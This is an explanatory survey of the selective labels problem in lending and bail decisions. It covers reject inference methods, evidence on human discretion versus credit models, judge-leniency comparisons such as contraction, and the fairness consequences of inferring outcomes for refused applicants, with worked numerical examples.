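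A loan reviewer can confirm a false belief in a similar way. Suppose homeowners and renters both repay 90% of the time, but the reviewer thinks homeowners are safer and approves 90 of them and only 10 renters. The reviewer will see 81 homeowners and 9 renters repay, and if they remember totals instead of rates, they will recall nine times as many reliable homeowners. With only ten renters, one or two extra defaults could also make renters look riskier, and a reviewer who then stopped lending to them would never see evidence to the contrary.

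Elwin suggests that people cannot adjust for a biased sample even when they created the bias themselves. More recent attempts to identify individual participants' strategies, across three experiments, gave less pessimistic results. Many people seemed to judge new cases by their similarity to remembered ones, and most of these people filled in missing results with imagined failures. But almost as many fitted a Bayesian model, which uses probability theory to allow for how the cases were selected. Individuals were fairly consistent across tasks, and they relied more on remembered cases when unsure how a task worked.

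### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Overall accuracy barely changes when a reviewer becomes somewhat stricter, so experiments that measure accuracy show little harm. The acceptance rate and people's beliefs about the applicant pool change much more. Those changes matter a great deal to an applicant who would have repaid and to anyone who uses the verdicts as training data.

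Participants' initial beliefs also matter. Someone with no strong opinion can learn from accepted companies alone which facts predict profit, because those companies still vary. But a person who starts with a wrong belief may accept too few of the cases that could correct it, especially if every bad choice is penalized. Real reviewers are usually in the second position, since employers pay them to make good decisions rather than to experiment.

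The learners in these experiments also had favorable conditions. They judged hundreds of similar cases in a short time and got clear results on the ones they accepted. A loan officer may wait a year for the same information and by then have forgotten what led to the decision. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025) tested much shorter delays in the laboratory. In one experiment, participants who had to combine features in a way that is hard to put into words were 82% accurate with immediate feedback and 70% accurate with deferred feedback. For participants who needed only a rule that people could state, the figures were 75% and 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

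This suggests that delay harms the learning of a "feel" for good borrowers more than the learning of explicit rules, such as refusing anyone with two recent missed payments. However, the researchers excluded eleven participants who failed to learn, six of whom were trying to learn the rule with deferred feedback. The 72% may therefore overstate how well rule learning withstands delay, and the experiments did not test delays of months.

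### What lenders added to a credit score

The laboratory work does not settle whether experienced lenders know anything useful that a model doesn't. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested this with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half the companies, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. It told them to use their expertise and private information, but did not tell them they were in an experiment.

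The slider changed how these lenders distributed credit, with no detectable change in the total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved some credit towards customers with lower scores. The researchers recorded each customer's share of a lender's credit in December, then followed payments through January and February. The share of lending that became late fell 13% more for the lenders with sliders than for the others. Debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency. Customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

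Most of the decisions in the study changed the size of a credit line instead of refusing credit. Lenders could therefore still see the payment records of customers they doubted, which largely avoids the problem of selective labels.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the lenders with sliders did no better than the rest. Costello and colleagues think the model already captured most of the relevant information about these more visible customers. Lenders made larger changes for customers they had written comments about. They also made larger changes for newer customers, whom they say they investigate closely and about whom the model has little data. The lenders' advantage may therefore have come from knowing extra facts rather than from interpreting the available facts better.

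Lenders with sliders did worse on customers that many other suppliers also served. Late payments rose relative to the control group, and Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. But these lenders' total orders grew 68% more than the control group's, so they may have accepted riskier customers to win sales. The order data cover each lender as a whole, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from those customers. If lenders did accept more risk for sales, some high credit limits went to customers they doubted would pay, and a model trained to predict repayment from these limits would overestimate those customers' chances of paying.

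The study has several weaknesses. It covers only two months of results, and its main measure of default counts any bill that became up to 30 days late, which may cost a supplier very little. The researchers didn't register their choice of customer groups in advance, although they based it on earlier theories of lending. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board. Lenders without a slider could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less rather than people with machines. Earlier studies without random assignment had disagreed. Costello and colleagues cite one in which loan officers' discretion helped predict defaults and another in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently.

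### When to trust experience

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to settle a similar disagreement between research on errors in judgment and research on skilled professionals. They concluded that people can develop reliable intuitions if the environment is regular enough to predict and they have a good opportunity to learn its regularities. The first condition requires stable links between what a person can observe and what happens later, but not certainty. Poker meets it because good play improves a player's chances, even though the game involves a lot of luck. The second condition requires long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, which fits Einhorn and Hogarth's account of how confidence grows.

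The suppliers in Costello's experiment were in a relatively good position to learn because they dealt with the same customers repeatedly and found out within weeks whether a bill was late. Fraud investigators who phone cardholders get answers even faster, but fraudsters keep changing the signs to look for. Consumer loan officers have fairly stable evidence, but their feedback is slow and incomplete. Security analysts get the least feedback, and agreement among experienced analysts can't make up for that.

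The American Express finding from the first section illustrates the difference between the two conditions. A decision tree beat loan officers on borderline applicants, so the applications must have contained useful evidence, and an unpredictable environment can't fully explain the officers' errors. Poor feedback is one possible explanation, but the available account doesn't cover which results the officers saw.

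A reviewer who has learned little from past outcomes can still add information. For example, a supplier may know that a customer has just won a large order when the model lacks that information, and it takes no special intuition to see that the order matters. But when the reviewer and the model have the same file, the reviewer's verdict adds something only if the reviewer weighs the evidence better, and that skill depends on feedback.

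Lenders could give trainees faster feedback by using old cases. A trainee could judge a two-year-old application, learn the result immediately, and get through hundreds of finished loans in a few weeks. But the lender would have results only for applicants earlier reviewers approved, so trainees could learn to spot bad approvals without learning which refusals were mistakes.

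## What can a lender infer about the applicants it refused?

A lender's software learns from approved applicants but has to score everyone who applies, so it has the same gap in its training as the trainees do. Lenders use reject inference to fill the gap with estimates.

The two groups can be very different. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had chosen in the usual way.

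### Why approved loans mislead a model

Suppose 100 applicants have missed payments on earlier loans. Twenty of them have large savings, and one of those 20 would default. Of the other 80, 24 would default. A reviewer asks about savings, approves only the 20, and doesn't record the reason. In the lender's data, 5% of borrowers with missed payments default, so a model trained on the data treats missed payments as harmless. If the lender lets the model decide, the model will approve people like the other 80, and 30% of them will default.

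Recording savings would help, because the model could then tell the two groups apart. But the lender would still have no repayment records for people with missed payments and no savings. The model would have to estimate their risk from people who have only one of those problems.

Testing the model on other approved applicants won't reveal the error. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used data from a British lender that accepted almost everyone who applied for one product in 1997. Crook and Banasik could therefore treat some applicants as refused and still see how they repaid. A model built on only the safest fifth classified 89% of other applicants from that fifth correctly, but only 70% of all applicants. Its AUC, the measure of ranking introduced earlier, was 0.865 on the safest fifth and 0.782 on everyone.

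### Recorded and unrecorded reasons

Let $X$ be an applicant's recorded characteristics, $Y$ whether they would default, and $A$ whether the lender approves them. Refusals are explained by the recorded data if

$$P(A=1\mid X,Y)=P(A=1\mid X)$$

Statisticians call the refused applicants' outcomes "missing at random" when approved and refused applicants with the same $X$ default at the same rate, even if the lender refused people by a strict rule. A lender meets this condition if it always follows one scorecard and keeps all the data the scorecard uses.

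The condition fails if the decision also depended on something that predicts default and isn't in $X$, such as the savings in the example. Statisticians call this "missing not at random". Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, when the scorecard doesn't include such orders. The problem can also arise later if privacy rules force a lender to drop a characteristic that an old scorecard used, because the remaining data no longer explain the old refusals.

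A lender can't tell from its own records which case it is in, because the test would require the refused applicants' outcomes. In public data, funded and refused applications can also be hard to compare. LendingClub released 151 fields about its funded loans but only nine about refused applications, and some fields that look alike measure different things. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the credit department may already have reduced the amount shown for a funded loan, while a refused application shows the full amount requested.

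### From 5% to 55%

Imagine 200 applicants with the same credit score and the same recorded characteristics. The lender approved 100, of whom 10 defaulted, and refused the other 100. If $D$ of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for the whole band is

$$\frac{10+D}{200}$$

Since $D$ can be anything from 0 to 100, the rate can range from 5% to 55%. More applicants in the same proportions would not narrow this range. For LendingClub's 2012 applications, *Hidden Tails* reports 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which defaulted, and 337,277 refusals. Without assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%.

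Every method of reject inference picks a value in this range by assuming something about the refused applicants.

| Assumption about the 100 refused applicants | How many would default | Default rate for the band |
|---|---|---|
| All would repay | 0 | 5% |
| They default at the same rate as approved applicants (reweighting) | 10 | 10% |
| They default at twice that rate (parcelling with a factor of 2) | 20 | 15% |
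| Unrecorded reasons for approval and default have a correlation of −0.3 (Heckman) | 22 | 16% |
| The same correlation is −0.5 (Heckman) | 34 | 22% |
| Their chance of default equals their chance of refusal (fuzzy augmentation) | 50 | 30% |
| All would default | 100 | 55% |

*Reweighting*, also called augmentation, lets approved applicants stand in for similar refused ones. The lender first models its own approvals and sorts applicants into bands by their chance of approval. In a band with $A_j$ approved and $R_j$ refused applicants, each approved one gets the weight

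$$\frac{A_j+R_j}{A_j}$$

In the example, each approved applicant counts twice, so the 10 defaults become 20 out of 200. The lender then trains its default model on the weighted records. This works only if the recorded data explain the refusals and every band includes some approved applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that in LendingClub's 2014 data, the lowest credit score on a funded loan was 662, and 66% of the refused applications were below that. Weighting can't supply repayment records for scores at which nobody got a loan. Large weights also make estimates less reliable, because a few people stand in for many. At a German bank that Bücker studied, weighting left 4,000 repayment records with about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

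In *extrapolation*, the lender trains a model of default on approved applicants, uses it to predict the outcomes of refused ones, and then trains a second model on both groups. This assumes that the pattern among approved applicants continues outside the range where the lender has seen it. In the example, the first model would give each refused applicant a 10% chance of default. But many lenders turn these predictions into yes-or-no labels. With a cut-off of 50%, all 100 refused applicants would count as "good", and the band's default rate would drop to 5%, the lowest value possible.

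*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) describes a variant called fuzzy augmentation. It enters each refused applicant twice, once as a repayer, weighted by the chance of approval, and once as a defaulter, weighted by the chance of refusal. This avoids having to label each applicant as one or the other, but it treats the lender's past decisions as if they were repayment forecasts.

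*Parcelling* lets the lender assume that refused applicants are riskier than accepted applicants with similar scores. The lender divides applicants into score bands, multiplies each band's observed default rate by a number chosen by judgment, and randomly labels refused applicants in that band as defaulting or repaying to match the new rate. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when refusals depend on unrecorded factors, nobody can test whether such a judgment is right.

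*Heckman's selection correction*, published by the economist James Heckman in 1979, models approval and default together. In its version for yes-or-no outcomes, the bivariate probit, the lender approves an applicant if $a(X)+u>0$, and the applicant defaults if $b(X)+v>0$. The terms $u$ and $v$ stand for everything unrecorded and are assumed to be jointly normal. If reviewers notice real signs of trouble, applicants with a high $u$ tend to have a low $v$, so the correlation is negative. The table shows how much the result depends on this correlation, and all the values in it fit the band's data equally well. To estimate the correlation reliably, a lender needs something that affects approval but not repayment, such as which reviewer happened to get the application.

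A lender can look for the missing outcomes in credit bureau data instead of modelling them. Bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so they may show how a refused applicant handled a loan from someone else. Suppose 40 of the 100 refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and 8 of them defaulted. If they would have done the same with this lender, the band's default rate must be between 9% and 39%, depending on the other 60. If those 60 would also have defaulted at 20%, the band's rate is 15%. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases in which this approach brought estimated default rates much closer to the actual ones. However, *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that buying such data is unrealistic for some lenders.

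The refusal itself may also change how the other loan turns out. An applicant who tries several lenders may accumulate credit checks, which can lower their credit score. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a 14-day cut-off in how scores count these checks to estimate the effect of one more. The extra check lowered scores by five points on average. It raised the default rate over two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative marks on their credit records, but did not change it among people with clean records. Bureau data could therefore make some refused applicants look riskier than they would have been with the first lender.

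### A variable that could settle the matter

The lender's own data can narrow the range if they include a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts default but does not itself affect approval. Suppose half of the 200 applicants have such a trait. The lender approved 44 of the 100 applicants with the trait, and 8 of those 44 defaulted. It approved 56 of the 100 without it, and 2 of those 56 defaulted.

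Since the trait did not affect approval directly, future repayers must have had the same chance of approval, $p_G$, in both groups, and future defaulters the same chance, $p_D$. Dividing the approved applicants of each type by their chance of approval has to give 100 people in each group:

$$\frac{36}{p_G}+\frac{8}{p_D}=100,\qquad \frac{54}{p_G}+\frac{2}{p_D}=100$$

The solution is $p_G=0.6$ and $p_D=0.2$. The 90 approved repayers therefore represent 150 people and the 10 approved defaulters represent 50, so the band's default rate is 25%. If the trait had not predicted default, the two equations would have been the same, and the lender would have learned nothing.

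Lenders rarely have such a variable, because they look for facts that predict default and then base their decisions on them. Bücker re-examined a study he had co-written of 9,780 applications to the German bank. The study used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable because that number had almost no influence on approval. But it also barely predicted default, with a test statistic of 0.33 when Bücker's standard is at least 10. Of the bank's 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score met that standard, but it was also one of the strongest influences on approval. Bücker also screened six characteristics in LendingClub's 2014 data and found no usable shadow variable.

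### Tests with known outcomes

In Crook and Banasik's data, a lender would have gained little from knowing the outcomes of the applicants it refused. The lender's usual rules would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants. A model trained only on those applicants had an AUC of 0.782 when tested on everyone, while a model trained on all applicants' outcomes reached 0.784. Even perfect reject inference could therefore have added only 0.002, and reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.777.

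Keeping only the safest fifth of applicants left more room for improvement. Training on everyone would have raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.805, but reweighting lowered it to 0.737. Extrapolation barely changed the share of correct classifications, which was 69.8% instead of 70.2%, and Crook and Banasik called it "both useless and harmless". Banasik's *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* reports that the bivariate probit achieved only a small part of the possible gain on the same data.

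Knowing the default rate for all applicants did help. A model trained on everyone classified 73.7% of applicants correctly, compared with 70.2% for the model trained on the safest fifth. When the researchers used the overall default rate to adjust the second model's cut-off, it reached 72.6%. The lender could thus have recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy from that rate alone, without working out which refused applicants would have repaid.

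Those results come from one product and models with at most 46 variables. Kozodoi and colleagues had 2,409 characteristics for each of Monedo's applicants. Their data covered 39,579 approved applications, 18,047 refused ones and the 1,967 random approvals. They kept the random approvals for testing, to see how each method worked on the kind of people who apply.

Their method builds on *self-learning*, in which a model labels the refused applicants it is most confident about, adds them to the training data, and repeats the process. Self-learning assumes that the confident predictions are right. If they are wrong, each round trains the model on its own mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues try to limit this in what they call *bias-aware self-learning*:

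1. An algorithm measures how closely each refused applicant resembles the approved ones. It removes the least similar, whose outcomes are hard to predict, and the most similar, who add little new information.
2. A simple logistic regression scores a random sample of those who remain. It labels only the applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, and labels more defaulters than repayers because refused applicants are usually riskier.
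3. A more powerful model trains on the approved applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. The process repeats until the second model's estimated performance stops improving.

The table compares this method with others on the random approvals. The last column shows the default rate among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
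|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman correction, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the older methods did about as well as ignoring refused applicants, and some did much worse. Bias-aware self-learning cut the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. If the lender accepted 30% of the test sample, or about 590 people, that would mean about ten fewer defaulters. The researchers found the improvement statistically significant, but their 100 results for each method came from resampling the same test group. Testing the methods on a second group of randomly approved applicants would be a stronger check.

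To estimate profits, the researchers assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, using American loan statistics rather than Monedo's accounts. By their formula, a lender that recovers half of what defaulters owe would earn about $3.90 more per loan than if it ignored refused applicants, and about $3 more than if it used reweighting.

### Knowing how wrong the score is

Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by improving how a lender tests its model. Their *Bayesian evaluation* includes refused applicants in the test data and takes each one's chance of default from the lender's existing scores. An applicant with a 30% chance is randomly labeled "default" 30% of the time and "repay" otherwise. The method measures the model's performance with these labels, repeats this with newly drawn labels, and averages the results.

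Estimates of the AUC on the random approvals were off by 0.123 when testing used only approved applicants, and by 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. Bayesian evaluation also cut the error in the estimated default rate among accepted applicants from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. A lender that expects too few defaults will approve too many people, and a more realistic forecast helps prevent this. In the profit simulation, choosing an acceptance rate with the better forecasts earned up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent. The paper also reports a gain of $29.27 per loan, or about 8%, but this is hard to reconcile with 5.67 cents per dollar, which is about $21 on a $375 loan.

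Bayesian evaluation also relies on the existing scores being accurate. If they give the 100 refused applicants in the earlier example a 10% chance of default, it will put the band's rate at about 10%, even if the reviewer refused people for good reasons that the scores don't reflect. In simulations, using badly distorted scores still gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants, but the remaining error could be large. In one simulation, a test on past approvals predicted a default rate of 1.4% among accepted applicants, when the actual rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation cut the average error only by about half.

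Several of the researchers worked at Monedo when they did the study, and the company's approval process was fully automated. Its recorded data probably explained most of its refusals, which makes inference easier. In the simulations, once staff overrode the scorecard on more than about 20% of applications for reasons missing from the data, the Heckman correction did better than bias-aware self-learning. The evidence for bias-aware self-learning is therefore weakest for lenders that rely heavily on human judgment. The method improved the simulated models only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, although this limit depended on the assumption that just 30% of applicants were good risks.

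Payment companies face a similar problem because they never find out whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes the reward that trains a fraud-blocking system, and part of this reward depends on how newer risk models score the blocked payments. The system's precision, weighted by the money involved, was 3.36 percentage points higher than that of a system trained only on approved payments. The paper cautions that this reward can pass on the old system's bias if the company blocked a payment because of information the newer models lack.

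### Two measures that disagree

Most lenders have no random approvals to test on. Ribeiro and Raimundo use a different measure, kickout, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) introduced for this situation. It compares a new model with one trained only on approved applicants, based on which known borrowers the new model would drop to make room for applicants the lender had refused. In effect, kickout is the share of known defaulters dropped minus the share of known repayers dropped. If the old model accepts 100 defaulters and 900 repayers, and the new one drops 40 defaulters and 90 repayers, kickout is 40% minus 10%, or 0.3.

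Their method, *Confident Inlier Extrapolation*, also adds refused applicants in rounds. It compares them separately with known repayers and defaulters, and labels only those who resemble one of these groups and get a confident prediction. On LendingClub data from 2009 to 2012, ignoring refused applicants gave the best AUC in most years. The new method's AUC was usually within 1% of that, and its average kickout was the best in most years. Another method, which gives similar applicants the same label, had the lowest AUC every year but the best average kickout in the later years. In separate tests with simulated refusals, each extra round of the new method tended to raise kickout and lower AUC.

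Ribeiro and Raimundo present this as a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on the whole applicant population. But their AUC covers only approved applicants, and kickout counts only the known borrowers who lose their places. Neither measures whether the refused applicants who replace them would repay. A model could drop 40 known defaulters, accept 60 previously refused applicants who would default, and still score well on kickout. The researchers also chose the number of rounds partly by kickout, which gave their method an advantage on that measure. Random approvals like Monedo's would show whether a higher kickout leads to fewer defaults.

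### Inference and fairness

Reviewers may refuse one group of people more often without good reason. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, notes that ignoring refused applicants can entrench this bias, but reject inference can also amplify it. The abstract adds that researchers disagree about whether reject inference works at all, and some attribute any gains to chance.

To see how the bias could grow, suppose the 200 applicants in the earlier example belong to two groups of 100, and 10% of each group would default. The lender approved 80 people from the first group and only 20 from the second. Parcelling with a factor of 2 assumes that 20% of refused applicants would default. The estimated default rate is then 12% for the first group and 18% for the second, even though the groups are equally risky, because the lender refused more people from the second group.

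Reweighting would give the correct 10% for both groups in this case, but its estimate for the second group would rest on only 20 people. Reweighting would also give a wrong estimate if the reviewers had good reasons for the extra refusals. The right choice of method depends on why the lender refused people, and the data don't include those reasons.

Ribeiro and Raimundo describe their method as fairer and more inclusive, but they leave it to future research to measure its effect on marginalised groups. Accepting more people who resemble refused applicants could help a disadvantaged group, or it could just change which of its members are accepted.

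### Refusals that confirm themselves

A wrong refusal can also affect every later decision. In what machine-learning researchers call the *bank loan problem*, a model decides on applicants one after another, learns the outcome only for those it accepts, and keeps retraining on the results. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) describes how such a model can keep wrongly refusing the same kinds of applicants, much like the earlier reviewer who stopped lending to renters after a few defaults.

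Suppose a lender makes ten trial loans to each of 20 types of small business and stops lending to any type with a default rate above 15%. If the true rate is 10% for all of them, about five types will have at least two defaults in ten by bad luck. The lender will stop lending to those five, so their recorded default rates will stay at 20% or more. If a type with a true default rate of 25% instead has no more than one default in the trial, the lender will keep lending to it, soon see more defaults, and correct its mistake.

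A lender that always acts on its best current estimate will accumulate wrong refusals. The risk is greatest for groups with few past loans, because the lender's estimates for them are the least certain. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) argues that a lender that ignores this uncertainty can systematically disadvantage minority groups.

One remedy is to be optimistic about uncertain applicants. The 2021 method adds applicants to the training data as if they had repaid, which makes the model more willing to accept similar applicants. If those accepted default, the real outcomes correct the model. But *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) found that applying this optimism to every applicant greatly increased the number of bad loans. Its method instead trains the model on a representation of the data that makes accepted applicants hard to distinguish from new ones,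 which helps the model find more of the good applicants.

A lender may not notice that it needs a remedy, because accuracy, its usual measure of success, can improve as the problem gets worse. A model can be highly accurate without catching any defaulters, like the one in the first section that approved everybody. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested several reject inference methods through repeated retraining on three sets of credit data. They found that accuracy could rise while recall, the share of defaulters that the model correctly refuses, collapsed. They also found that deliberately approving 2% to 5% of the applicants the lender would have refused was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

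## Can lenient reviewers or random checks recover the missing outcomes?

One reviewer may refuse a loan applicant whom a more lenient colleague would have approved. If applications reach them more or less at random, the colleague's loans show how some of the loans the stricter reviewer refused would have turned out. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on bail, because judges in the same court handle similar defendants and release very different shares of them.

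### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced *contraction*, a method that compares a model with human decision-makers using only observed outcomes. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. One releases 90% and the other 70%. A released defendant "fails" by missing a court hearing.

1. Take the lenient judge's cases. The court knows how all 900 released defendants behaved.
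2. Have the model, trained on other cases, rank those 900 by risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, which leaves 700 and so matches the strict judge's release rate.
4. Count the failures among the 700 and compare them with the strict judge's.

| | Released, out of 1,000 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 49 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the model's 200 | 700 | 35 |

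In this hypothetical case the model has 14 fewer failures at the same release rate, and nobody had to guess an outcome.

The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants. If the lenient judge mostly sat on days with minor offences, those 900 people would have been safer whoever chose them. The comparison also needs many cases. With 1,000 defendants per judge, a gap of 14 failures is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. With 5,000 each, the same difference in rates would be 3.5 standard errors. A lender can easily assign applications to reviewers at random, but its most lenient reviewer may not handle enough applications for the comparison.

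The lenient judge's 100 refusals also help the model somewhat, because the test leaves those people out. Working alone, the model might have released 20 of them and refused 20 others. If 33 of its remaining 680 releases failed, its total failures would be between 33 and 53, because the outcomes of those 20 people are unknown. The strict judge had 49 failures, so the model could have done better or worse. Contraction therefore tests a model that adds refusals to a lenient person's decisions, which is not quite the same as testing one that replaces the person.

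*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the same logic to more than half a million New York City defendants, dividing judges into fifths by leniency. The strictest fifth's jailing rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth's, and crime among their defendants was about 31% lower. Crime in this study mostly means missed court dates. An algorithm choosing whom else to jail from among the defendants the most lenient judges released could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate only about 11 points. Raising it the full 22 points could have cut crime by about half.

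The study's best-known figures come from a separate simulation of a city-wide policy, in which the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures require a stronger assumption because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to use similar defendants who were released to estimate how those people would have behaved.

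Judges might still know things that the algorithm doesn't, but whether human discretion adds anything seems to depend a good deal on the setting. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The suppliers in Costello's experiment did better with their discretion, at least for customers about whom the model had little data.

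### Beyond the most lenient judge

Contraction can't evaluate a release rate of 95% when no judge releases more than 90%. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, get past this limit by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. They plot each judge's failure rate against the judge's release rate and extend the line to 100% release. In the example, 7% of the strict judge's releases fail and 10% of the lenient judge's do, so a straight line reaches 11.5% at full release. That means 115 failures per 1,000 defendants, including 25 among the 100 whom the lenient judge refused to release.

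A curve through the same points could give a different answer. The outcomes alone show only that between 90 and 190 of the 1,000 would fail, because any number of the 100 cases the lenient judge refused might have failed.

Arnold and colleagues used the method to measure racial discrimination by an algorithm in New York, where judges released 73% of defendants on average. Although its training data did not include defendants' race, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. Comparing only released defendants could have given a different figure, because judges chose whom to release.

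Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when differences between reviewers are enough to recover the failure rate exactly. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if a defendant would fail, $D$ be 1 if the judge releases them, $Y$ the outcome the court sees and $Z$ the judge. Under certain conditions, the failure rate among defendants with recorded characteristics $X$ is

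$$P(Y^*=1\mid X)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY,Z\mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D,Z\mid X)}$$

With two judges, this is the difference in observed failures divided by the difference in release rates. If all the defendants in the example have the same recorded characteristics, the answer is $(0.090-0.049)/(0.90-0.70)$, or 20.5%.

But at most 190 of the 1,000 defendants could fail, so a failure rate of 20.5% is impossible. The formula treats the extra 200 people the lenient judge released, who account for 41 more failures, as typical of all defendants, but they aren't, because the strict judge detained the riskier ones. The formula works only if the difference in leniency between judges is unrelated to any risk that the data don't record. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most uses. When it fails, they calculate the range of possible failure rates and train a model to perform as well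 as it can in the worst case within that range.

### When every reviewer agrees

None of these methods helps with people whom every reviewer refuses. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no lenient judge to learn from and no released cases to reweight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues handle such cases by treating the experts' agreement as the outcome. They train a model to predict the human decision. Where the predicted chance of seeing an outcome is below 5%, they record the experts' judgment as the true outcome in the training data. They then train a second model on these cases and those with observed outcomes, and can weight the observed cases to correct for the remaining selection bias.

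The researchers tried this method on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and for the investigated reports, the data included whether the child was living away from home within two years. Adding the workers' confident decisions didn't change overall performance, probably because there were few reports that workers were almost certain to dismiss. The method helped a lot in a second test with partly artificial labels, but the researchers had built those labels so that the workers' confident dismissals were always correct. The test therefore didn't cover cases where experts agree on a mistake.

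A lender could easily run into that problem. Suppose its reviewers expect recent immigrants to default and approve only 3 in 100 of them, when 80% would repay. The method would record the other 97 as defaulters, and about 78 of those labels would be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues left this case to future work.

The argument for using expert agreement is stronger when the recorded outcome captures only part of what the experts care about. A call worker, for example, considers many kinds of harm besides a child's removal from home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes past expert decisions as a rich but imperfect source of information. But a model trained on both outcomes and expert opinions predicts a mixture of the two, and the lender or agency using it should know that.

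Inferring missing outcomes from judges' votes still requires assumptions. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares nine ways to infer how a human rights court's Grand Chamber would have decided cases that only a seven-judge Chamber heard. One method uses the share of judges who found a violation, so a 4–3 vote for a violation becomes 0.57. Another presumes that the judges who found a violation were right, and a third presumes that those who found none were right.

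Inconsistent reviewers can be more useful than consistent ones for recovering missing outcomes. A biased but erratic manager will sometimes hire a person they would normally turn down, and the company then learns how that person performs. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* models this effect and finds that the inconsistency can help an algorithm learn to be less biased than the managers. Removing the bias completely requires extreme conditions, though, so the paper predicts that algorithms will reduce it rather than eliminate it.

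### What theory can settle without new outcomes

Most recent results describe how much remains unknown. Bücker studied a German bank that accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted, and refused another 5,780. The default rate for all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. Bücker concludes that the bank's data are not enough to determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct.

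Some decisions are clearly wrong wherever in such a range the true value lies. Suppose a lender's algorithm refuses everyone with a certain profile. Earlier reviewers approved 90 of 100 such applicants, and 5 of those 90 defaulted. Even if the other 10 would all have defaulted, 85 of the 100 would have repaid, so approving the whole group is more accurate than refusing it. If the lender makes this change for two groups of equal size, both approval rates rise by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

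Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates, and they test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm an efficient compromise between the two. If none would, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the algorithm passes, the lender knows only that the data can't rule out that it is an efficient compromise. Liu, Molinari and Velez have not yet published applications to real data.

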